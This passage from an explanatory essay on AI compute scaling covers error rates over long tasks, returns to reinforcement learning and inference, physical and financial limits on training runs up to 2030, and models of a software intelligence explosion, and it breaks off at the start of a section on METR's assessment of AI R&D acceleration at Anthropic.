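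All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. They did much worse over many turns. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by the fifteenth turn. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. But because each family had at most four sizes, Sinha and colleagues thought they had too little data to fit a scaling law.

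The researchers then asked leading models to do as many steps as possible in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432, Grok 4 did 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120. Even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not do more than six without reasoning first. This ranking does not follow training compute. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, yet GPT-5 did more than five times as many steps and probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. Training methods and reasoning must account for much of the difference.

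The formula also simplifies how models fail. In the experiment, models that didn't reason made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Making the models larger did not fix this, but reasoning did. The formula also ignores that models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes on real tasks. Ord had proposed a similar model for software tasks, with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he accepted later work by Gus Hamilton which found that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of the task length that models can complete with 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20 from those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Claims about very high reliability are therefore much less certain than claims about 50% reliability.

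Another gap in the reply to Ord is that nobody has shown that halving the reducible loss halves the errors per step. If it did, a hundredfold increase in compute would only double the length of the tasks a model can complete. The task lengths METR measured doubled about every seven months, so they doubled roughly five times in the three years that compute took to grow a hundredfold. Most of that growth must have come from something other than the fall in loss that the formula predicts, such as better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

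### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

A developer can also spend compute on reinforcement learning after pretraining, or on inference, the computation a model does each time someone uses it. Inference compute rises when a model reasons for longer before answering.

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimates the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning from a chart that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a model would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to climb from 20% to 80%. OpenAI's results for its next reasoning model, o3, were broadly consistent with this, with the score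 rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

Ord then compared this with pretraining. Earlier estimates had suggested that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would require about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

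Early increases in reinforcement learning compute were cheap because developers had spent so little on it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 put Grok 4 at about that point. Ord concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over and that nobody could afford to scale reinforcement learning enough for another jump as large as one between GPT generations.

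Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to solve a problem that a model can already solve, but questions Ord's numbers. OpenAI had removed the figures from the horizontal axis of the o1 chart, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one comparison, a newer form of reinforcement learning improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one, though with far less compute than o1 used. If a method like that doubled the slope for leading models, Ord's millionfold increase would become a thousandfold one, which would still be worse than pretraining, but by a much smaller margin. Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning enables models to do some tasks that no amount of inference made possible before, so Ord's exchange rate doesn't apply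 to those tasks.

The cost of longer reasoning also falls quickly once a model has reached a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Anyone who wants the best available performance still pays the high initial price for each task.

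Ord's forecast is milder than the millionfold figure suggests. In February 2026 he expected the contribution of extra compute to AI progress to fall by roughly half, with a noticeable slowdown in 2027 or later. He thought companies could still increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that. He also warned that benchmarks might now overstate general progress, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and developers concentrate on those tasks.

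Running many agents in parallel is a newer way to use inference compute. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports Ord's estimate that using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. A group of four agents used about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same result, but could in theory finish in half the time. Returns therefore diminish here as well, and the main benefit of adding agents is speed.

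### The Mythos jump

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a recent case in which a larger model may have brought an unusually large gain. Anthropic calculated its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using both internal and public benchmarks. On this index, its earlier models had improved at a nearly constant rate of about 15.5 points a year. On Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos about 161 two months later. At the earlier rate, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

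The slope of progress rose 1.9-fold if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends almost entirely on Mythos. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI, but kept the details secret. A bigger training run is another likely cause. According to leaks, Mythos belongs to a new tier above the Opus models, and outsiders guess that it used about three to seven times as much training compute as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos, and Opus 4.7's score was back on the earlier trend line. This fits with much of the jump having come from Mythos's larger size, though Opus 4.7 may also have been too far along in development to benefit from what Anthropic had learned.

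The larger-model explanation allows a rough estimate of the return to compute. Ordinary progress would have added about 2.6 points in two months, which leaves 5.4 points to explain. If the extra compute produced all of those, and if Opus 4.6 used about as much compute as Opus 4, a hundredfold increase would add about 13 to 23 points, or 10 to 18 months of progress at the earlier pace. The true return would be lower if new methods contributed, and higher if Opus 4.6 had already used more compute than Opus 4. The estimate rests on too many guesses to show more than that the jump is compatible with a useful but undramatic return to scale.

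### Three shapes of return

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how capability grows with compute. If the growth is logarithmic, each hundredfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. If it follows a power law, each increase multiplies capability by the same factor. If there is a threshold, extra compute makes little practical difference until the model can do an entire job, and a great deal of difference after that.

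A single underlying improvement can produce all of these. The table shows a hypothetical model whose error rate per step starts at 1% and halves with each hundredfold increase in compute.

| Hundredfold steps | Errors per step | Task length at 50% success | Chance of finishing a 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 69 steps | 0.004% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 138 steps | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 277 steps | 8% |
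| 3 | 0.125% | 554 steps | 29% |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 1,109 steps | 54% |

Task length doubles with each hundredfold increase in compute, so it follows a power law. An index that counts doublings would rise by one point each time, which is a logarithmic return. Someone who needs a 1,000-step task done would see almost no value in the first two increases and a breakthrough in the next two.

The plateau argument is strongest if capability grows logarithmically with compute. If AGI is ten points away and each hundredfold increase adds two, three more increases will not reach it. At recent rates of improvement in chips, each increase costs about 36 times as much as the last for the same gain. If an AI trained its own successors with slightly more compute each time, each would be only slightly better than the last, unless the AI also found better algorithms.

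A power law is more favourable if the value of AI rises with the length of the tasks it can do. But doubling the task length does not justify a 36-fold rise in training cost unless each doubling is worth far more than the one before, or far more people use the model. OpenAI has published a chart showing that its compute and revenue both grew about threefold a year, which could suggest that revenue rises in direct proportion to compute. Ord doubted that the extra compute had caused the extra revenue, and thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford.

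A threshold makes forecasting harder. AI research is the job that matters most here, and models could improve steadily for several generations and still be unable to do it unaided. A disappointing generation would then be weak evidence about the next one, and it would be sensible to spread one's probability over orders of magnitude, as Shulman did. The world could also run out of affordable steps just short of the threshold. In the table, a model has a 29% chance of finishing the long task after three steps. Better methods that halved its errors once more would raise that to 54% without a larger training run.

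## How many more hundredfold steps are possible?

By about 2030, developers will probably be able to train a model with a hundred times more compute than the largest model of 2026, and perhaps a few times more than that. Another hundredfold step would need roughly $15 trillion of hardware at 2030 prices and more power than all US power stations produced on average in 2023. It won't be possible until chips are much cheaper or the economy is much larger.

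Most discussions of the ceiling start from Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024. It examines whether training compute, then growing about fourfold a year, could physically keep growing at that rate until the end of the decade. It concludes that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then if someone were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

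A training run of 2e29 FLOP would use 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Under the old numbering, in which each generation used 100 times as much compute as the last, it would produce "GPT-6", while "GPT-7" would take 2e31 FLOP and "GPT-8" 2e33. The model that OpenAI actually released as GPT-6 must have used far less compute, because the largest data center of mid-2026 would need 7 to 14 years to perform 2e29 operations, depending on the numerical precision.

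The largest training runs with outside estimates used between 5e26 and 1e27 FLOP. Reaching 2e29 FLOP would take 200 to 400 times as much compute, or 1.15 to 1.3 hundredfold steps. To get there by the end of 2030, developers would have to multiply training compute by 3.1 to 3.6 each year from the release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. That is slower than the fourfold annual growth Epoch AI assumed, so the frontier is roughly on schedule so far.

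The 2024 analysis estimated the largest training run that each physical limit, taken separately, would allow by 2030. The last column shows how many hundredfold steps above 1e27 FLOP each estimate represents.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Hundredfold steps from 1e27 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1e28 to 3e29 | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Power across several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
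| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| Delays inside the computation | 3e30 to 1e32 | 1.7 to 2.5 |

### Electric power

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4e25 FLOP to train on a cluster that drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. By 2030, more efficient chips should cut the power needed by a factor of four, simpler arithmetic by two and longer runs by three. The larger run would then need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

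No single site comes close to that yet. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, had about 1.1 GW of capacity and $35 billion in capital costs when Epoch AI listed it as the largest known AI data center. But the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate it would reach 6 GW in 2028.

A developer can also split a training run across several sites, as Google reportedly did with Gemini Ultra. The sites need to exchange results only after each batch of training text. Epoch AI calculated that distance would add only about a tenth of a second to each exchange, even on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, and that enough cable could carry the data.

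The 2024 forecast of total supply now looks too low. It projected that AI data centers in the United States would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030, but AI was already drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026. OpenAI alone went from 0.2 GW to 1.9 GW in two years, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects more than 10 GW in 2027.

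More spending can increase the power supply, within limits. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, and Epoch AI estimated that powering the chips in 2030 would cost about 40% as much as the chips themselves. Expanding the grid takes longer: in the United States, new transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants have recently waited an average of five years to connect.

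A training run of 2e31 FLOP would draw about 600 GW at 2030 efficiency, more than the 477 GW that all US power stations together produced on average in 2023. If chip efficiency kept improving at the historical rate of 1.28 times a year, the same run would still need about 135 GW in 2036.

### Chips, memory and packaging

A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need almost 20 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that one company could get at most about a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need roughly 100 million of these chips for one company to do the run.

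Production has been well above that requirement. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be about 33 million. If annual sales then stayed at that level, the cumulative total would reach around 185 million by the end of 2030.

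Growth in the additions has slowed, though, from about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

The main components of an AI chip are the logic that does the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the advanced packaging that joins them. In 2024 Epoch AI expected memory and packaging to limit production, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* reports that packaging did become the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They can therefore still outbid phone makers for logic, but they have to wait for new production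 lines to get much more memory or packaging. Memory also rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

In an extreme case from the 2024 analysis, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips, devotes all of its advanced production to AI until 2030, leaving none for phones or laptops. The largest possible training run would then be between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP. GPT-7 would be at the top of that range.

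The growth in chip supply also means that training compute cannot keep growing at its present pace for long. It has grown about fivefold a year, but the world's total AI computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Developers have made up the difference by using a larger share of the world's chips and training for longer, and both have limits. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they expand a third faster than the industry, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

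### How long a run is worth

Running the same chips for longer is the cheapest way to get more operations out of them, but a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and worse methods. Suppose that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length T then delivers effective compute in proportion to

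T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. With algorithms improving 3 times a year and chips giving 1.35 times more compute per dollar, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

This is also Epoch AI's central estimate, with a range of 6 to 14 months. The training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and should reach the limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from five times a year to 3.6 times, unless developers added chips faster.

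The best length for a training run depends on how fast algorithms and chips improve. It is less than five months if algorithms improve tenfold a year, but would be more than three years if only chips improved. If algorithms stalled, it would therefore be worthwhile to train for several times longer than now, but a developer could make that gain only once.

Hardware also limits how fast a model can be trained. Each update has to finish before the next can begin, and each takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. Developers can put more text into each update, but beyond a certain size the extra text improves the model less. Epoch AI calculated that on 2024 hardware, these delays would stop a training run between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP. GPT-7 falls within that range, and GPT-8 exceeds it.

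### Training data

If developers balance model size and data in the usual way, a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as much text. The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web held roughly 500 trillion. A developer who trained on the whole indexed web could use about 8e28 FLOP, somewhat less than GPT-6 would require. GPT-6 would need about 800 trillion tokens, and GPT-7 about 8,000 trillion.

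Images, video and audio might triple the supply of training data. Epoch AI estimated that the total in 2030 will be equivalent to 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens, after allowing for repeated use and uncertain quality. GPT-6 needs an amount near the bottom of this range, so a data shortage could prevent it only if the actual supply is also near the bottom. GPT-7 would need a supply near the top.

Reinforcement learning has since eased the data problem, because a model's own attempts at tasks become practice material, but nobody knows whether such material can replace ordinary text over another two or four orders of magnitude. A shortage of data has not yet stopped progress in pretraining. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that pretraining was still giving gains in February 2026.

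### Construction and waiting

Larger projects take longer, and investors usually want to see how one project has paid off before they fund another ten times its size. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between the plan and the finished product. A company can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and a data center costing a few billion takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, existing chip factories may not be enough, and a new one takes four or five years.

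OpenAI's spending on compute grew from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. If that pace held, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or about 2035 with the longer waits included.

The predicted slowdown has yet to appear in spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Builders have also beaten the typical schedules. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and some of the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years.

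This is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks. The leading companies have expanded partly by renting data centers that already existed. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. Such deals require no construction, but they add nothing to the world's supply of computing power, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% that year. Once the companies need new chip factories, the waits of four or five years should start to matter.

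Plans for individual sites suggest fast but uneven growth. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to take the record for computing power at a single site in July, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, and to keep it until October 2027. No earlier record in the data, which start in August 2024, lasted six months. Meta's Hyperion site should then reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. With planned sites included, the record doubles about every seven months. If that continued, a single site would have the 20 million needed for GPT-6 around the middle of 2029.

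### What a generation costs

Douglas's series of training costs runs from $100 million for GPT-4 to $1 trillion, which would buy 2e29 FLOP if chip prices stayed fixed. But chips deliver about 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year, or about 11 times as much in 2030 as in 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4. A trillion-dollar run in 2030 could therefore reach about 2e30 FLOP, a tenth of what GPT-7 would need.

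Other people's cost estimates for the same generations vary widely. In a 2025 online discussion of AGI timelines, one participant's estimate was 60 times another's for GPT-6 and more than 200 times for GPT-8.

| Generation | A step means 100× raw compute | A step means 500× effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | $360 billion, for hardware bought in 2027 | $6 billion in 2028 |
| GPT-7 | about $13 trillion (interpolated) | $130 billion in 2031 |
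| GPT-8 | $450 trillion | about $2 trillion in 2034 |

The higher figures count the full purchase price of the hardware. To perform 2e29 operations in four months at 40% of theoretical speed, a developer would need about 30,000 racks of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chips, at about $12 million each. GPT-8 needs 10,000 times more compute, and the participant allowed for chips becoming eight times cheaper by then. But if the racks last four years, a four-month run uses up only about $30 billion of their value, so part of the gap is the difference between buying a data center and paying for one training run.

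Most of the rest comes from algorithms. In the lower estimates, GPT-7 costs 22 times as much as GPT-6 and has 500 times the effective compute. Better methods and cheaper chips have to supply the remaining factor of 23 within three years. The higher estimates come from a writer who doubted this and thought that algorithms improve by a factor of only about 1.5 a year when progress is measured across many orders of magnitude. If methods improved at that rate instead of by a factor of 3 a year, GPT-7 would cost about $1 trillion in 2031.

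The lower prices may be accurate estimates of what a given level of capability will cost. But algorithmic progress does not make a run of 2e31 FLOP any more feasible, because the run would still need enough chips and electricity to perform that many operations. At 2030 prices, the hardware would cost about $15 trillion, around an eighth of the world's annual output.

### Who pays, and what happens if they guess wrong

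Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The five largest cloud companies had paid for most of their share from earnings, but Epoch AI projected that their investment would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. They have turned to borrowing to cover the difference. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from financially sound companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

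The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one market is now more likely to spread to others. Companies often borrow through separate legal entities and guarantee the debts, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much they owe. The Bank thinks the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. Investors were already nervous. In one week in November, Nasdaq companies lost over $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered.

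A loss of confidence could therefore end the scale-up before any physical limit does. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most likely reasons growth would deviate from its trend, along with regulation, supply bottlenecks and the automation of AI research. Investors haven't lost confidence so far. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year, which makes it easier to find lenders.

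Even a company that expects AGI soon has reason to limit how much compute it orders, as Amodei explained to Patel. A developer has to order data centers a year or two before it can use them. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. If Amodei assumed this growth would continue, he could expect $1 trillion by the end of 2027 and order $1 trillion of compute a year to match, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the tenfold growth came a year late.

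Patel objected that a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for AGI, would surely be worth $5 trillion. Amodei replied that he was fairly confident about when the technology would arrive but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. He mentioned delays of one or two years, and five as an unlikely possibility. He also doubted that $1 trillion a year of compute would be much more useful than $300 billion. A developer gains a little from buying more compute but loses everything if it buys a year too early, so it buys less than its own forecasts would justify.

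This suggests that companies are more likely to take Douglas's hundredfold steps at the pace their revenue allows than to keep taking them until the money runs out. The last affordable step could therefore come later than physical limits alone would require, and if revenue disappoints, it may not come at all.

### Growth at the limit

Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 GW of computing capacity in 2026 and that the amount was tripling each year. That would mean about 100 GW in 2028 and 300 GW in 2029, with each gigawatt costing $10 billion to $15 billion a year. The United States added 250 GW of gas-fired power from 2000 to 2010. Amodei expected the tripling to end, because compute cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely, even if AI raises economic growth to 10% or 20% a year, as he thought it might.

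Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion by looking at spending. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, growing compute fourfold each year would require total investment to more than double annually, even as chips get cheaper. Investment would have to rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to at least $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks the world could sustain this only if AI had already begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

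The table shows how long a hundredfold step would take at different rates of growth. In these illustrative scenarios, the length of the largest run and its share of the world's chips stay constant.

| Scenario | Growth in spending | Compute per dollar | Growth in compute | Years per hundredfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' investment keeps its recent pace | 70% a year | 1.35× a year | 2.3× a year | 5.5 |
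| AI speeds up the economy | 15% a year | 1.35× a year | 1.55× a year | 10.5 |
| Spending grows with today's economy | 2% a year | 1.35× a year | 1.4× a year | 14 |
| Chips also improve more slowly | 2% a year | 1.2× a year | 1.2× a year | 23 |

In the third row, compute grows by a factor of 1.02 × 1.35, or about 1.4, each year, so a hundredfold increase takes ln 100 / ln 1.4, or about 14 years. From 2018 to 2023, OpenAI averaged about a year and seven months per hundredfold increase.

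The change would probably be less abrupt than it appears in the table. Chips last for several years, so the world's stock keeps growing for a while even if annual sales stay flat, which is why Epoch AI does not expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029. But if a developer trained a model with 2e29 FLOP in 2030 and compute then grew by a factor of only 1.4 a year, the next hundredfold step, to 2e31 FLOP, would come in about 2044.

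## Can AI speed up its own development without much larger training runs?

AI is probably already speeding up AI development at Anthropic, and faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. It is less clear whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress on a fixed stock of chips. The standard model of research gives an exact condition for this, which some estimates meet and others don't. If the condition holds, better software could multiply effective compute by a hundred several times over after larger training runs become unaffordable.

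### When research feeds on itself

Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling S helps as much as doubling compute, and let R be research effort. Economists who study technological progress use a simple formula for how fast S grows:

growth rate of S ∝ R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7), because some of them work on the same ideas. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate to 71% of what it was, unless research effort rises to compensate.

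As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If R grows at a steady rate n, the two effects eventually balance and S grows at the rate n × λ/β. The ratio λ/β is r, the return to research effort. In this example r is 1.4, so software doubles 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to S and the formula becomes:

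growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. In the example, λ − β is 0.2, so each doubling of software raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, and the pace doubles after five doublings. If the chips stay the same and the first doubling takes six months, the first five take about 23 months, the next five about 12 and the five after that about 6.

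Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates the same condition with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such AIs. If the next two doublings take six and 18 papers, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months, though real software would reach its limits long before then.

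The table shows what different values of r would mean if the first doubling took a month. It assumes that AI does all the research and that no work is duplicated, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Outcome in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 days | 100 days | About a 30-fold gain |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | About a 4,000-fold gain |
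| 1.2 | 27 days | 19 days | No finite limit after 9 months |
| 3 | 19 days | 5 days | No finite limit after 3 months |

Even the fizzle in the top row amounts to about three quarters of a hundredfold step within a year, but that depends on the first doubling taking only a month. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months in 2025. They expected the doubling time to fall to a month or two once companies could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

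### Estimates of the return to research effort

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates any AI research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI did this for several fields, and Eth and Davidson added a cruder estimate for algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
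| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition estimate is the most relevant to modern AI. Image-recognition systems doubled in efficiency about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They advised particular caution about the result.

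Eth and Davidson then adjusted the figures by judgment. Efficiency estimates miss much of the benefit of post-training and of entirely new capabilities, and they thought each could double r. That gave a range of 1 to 4, which they cut to 0.5 to 2 because a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without extra hardware for experiments. Five months later, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. They estimated a chance of about 60% that progress would accelerate, at least initially.

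These estimates are too weak to show whether an intelligence explosion would happen. The adjustments are large enough to change the result. Halving the image-recognition estimate of r gives 0.7, which is too low for an explosion, and doubling it gives 2.8, which is high enough. Counting researchers also misses changes in their quality. None of the detailed estimates is for language models, though Epoch AI's preliminary work suggested that r was at least as high for them as for image recognition.

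The biggest problem is that computing power was growing throughout the period. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments. Larger computers also gave researchers access to improvements that help most at large scale, such as the Transformer. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have no larger scales to explore.

Davidson and Houlden allow for scarce experiment compute by making research effort depend on both labour and compute. If labour has a weight of α and compute stays fixed, the exponent in the growth formula falls from λ − β to λα − β. In the example above, an α of 0.5 would lower the exponent from 0.2 to −0.15, so progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Someone could therefore accept the historical estimate of 1.4 and still reasonably doubt that software alone can sustain an explosion.

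### How much better software could get

An explosion would also have to end when software approached the best possible efficiency. Davidson and Houlden guess that this limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research. If so, effective compute could grow a hundredfold three to eight times, while raw compute will probably provide one such increase, or slightly more, by 2030.

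Most of the distance to the software limit would be covered after progress had stopped accelerating. In their model, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If the limit is six orders of magnitude away, or about 20 doublings, an r that started at 1.2 would drop below 1 after about three doublings, and progress would stop accelerating. If the limit is 16 orders of magnitude away, this would take about nine doublings.

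Progress could still be very fast for a while, because automation would speed it up at the start. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They estimate that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Given that initial speed-up, they estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They equate a year of recent progress with a tenfold gain in effective compute, so three years of progress equal one and a half hundredfold steps, and ten years equal five.

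Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They note that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expected much less progress. In 2025 the two doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, which is half of a hundredfold step on a log scale.

The human brain is the main evidence that software has a lot of room to improve. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate research will take 1e28 FLOP to train, which they estimate is about 10,000 times what a person needs for learning. That would put human learning at about 1e24 FLOP, which is what a brain performing 1e15 operations a second would do in 30 years. The largest training runs so far may have used close to 1e27 FLOP, which is about 1,000 times as much, or over 3,000 times as much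 if a lifetime of learning takes only 3e23 FLOP.

So an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person would be worth about 1.5 hundredfold steps in compute to today's developers, and 2 to a developer with a training run of 1e28 FLOP. The other 2 to 12 orders of magnitude in Davidson and Houlden's range would have to come from using better data and algorithms to learn more efficiently than people do. They admit this part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

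The comparison with the brain leaves out what evolution contributed, as Bricken pointed out to Patel. A developer might have to use compute to find an equivalent starting point, but only once. The comparison is also uncertain because nobody knows exactly which processes in a neuron count as computation. A tenfold error would change the gap by half of a hundredfold step on a logarithmic scale.

People and language models also learn different things. A person masters one or two professions, while a model absorbs material from nearly all of them, so some of its extra compute goes toward breadth. The brain's methods might run poorly on chips designed to multiply large tables of numbers. Even if none of this mattered, the brain would show only that better learning algorithms are possible. Researchers would still have to work out how to find them, and how long that took would depend on r.

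### What METR found at Anthropic

The best direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the evaluators worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the evaluators saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

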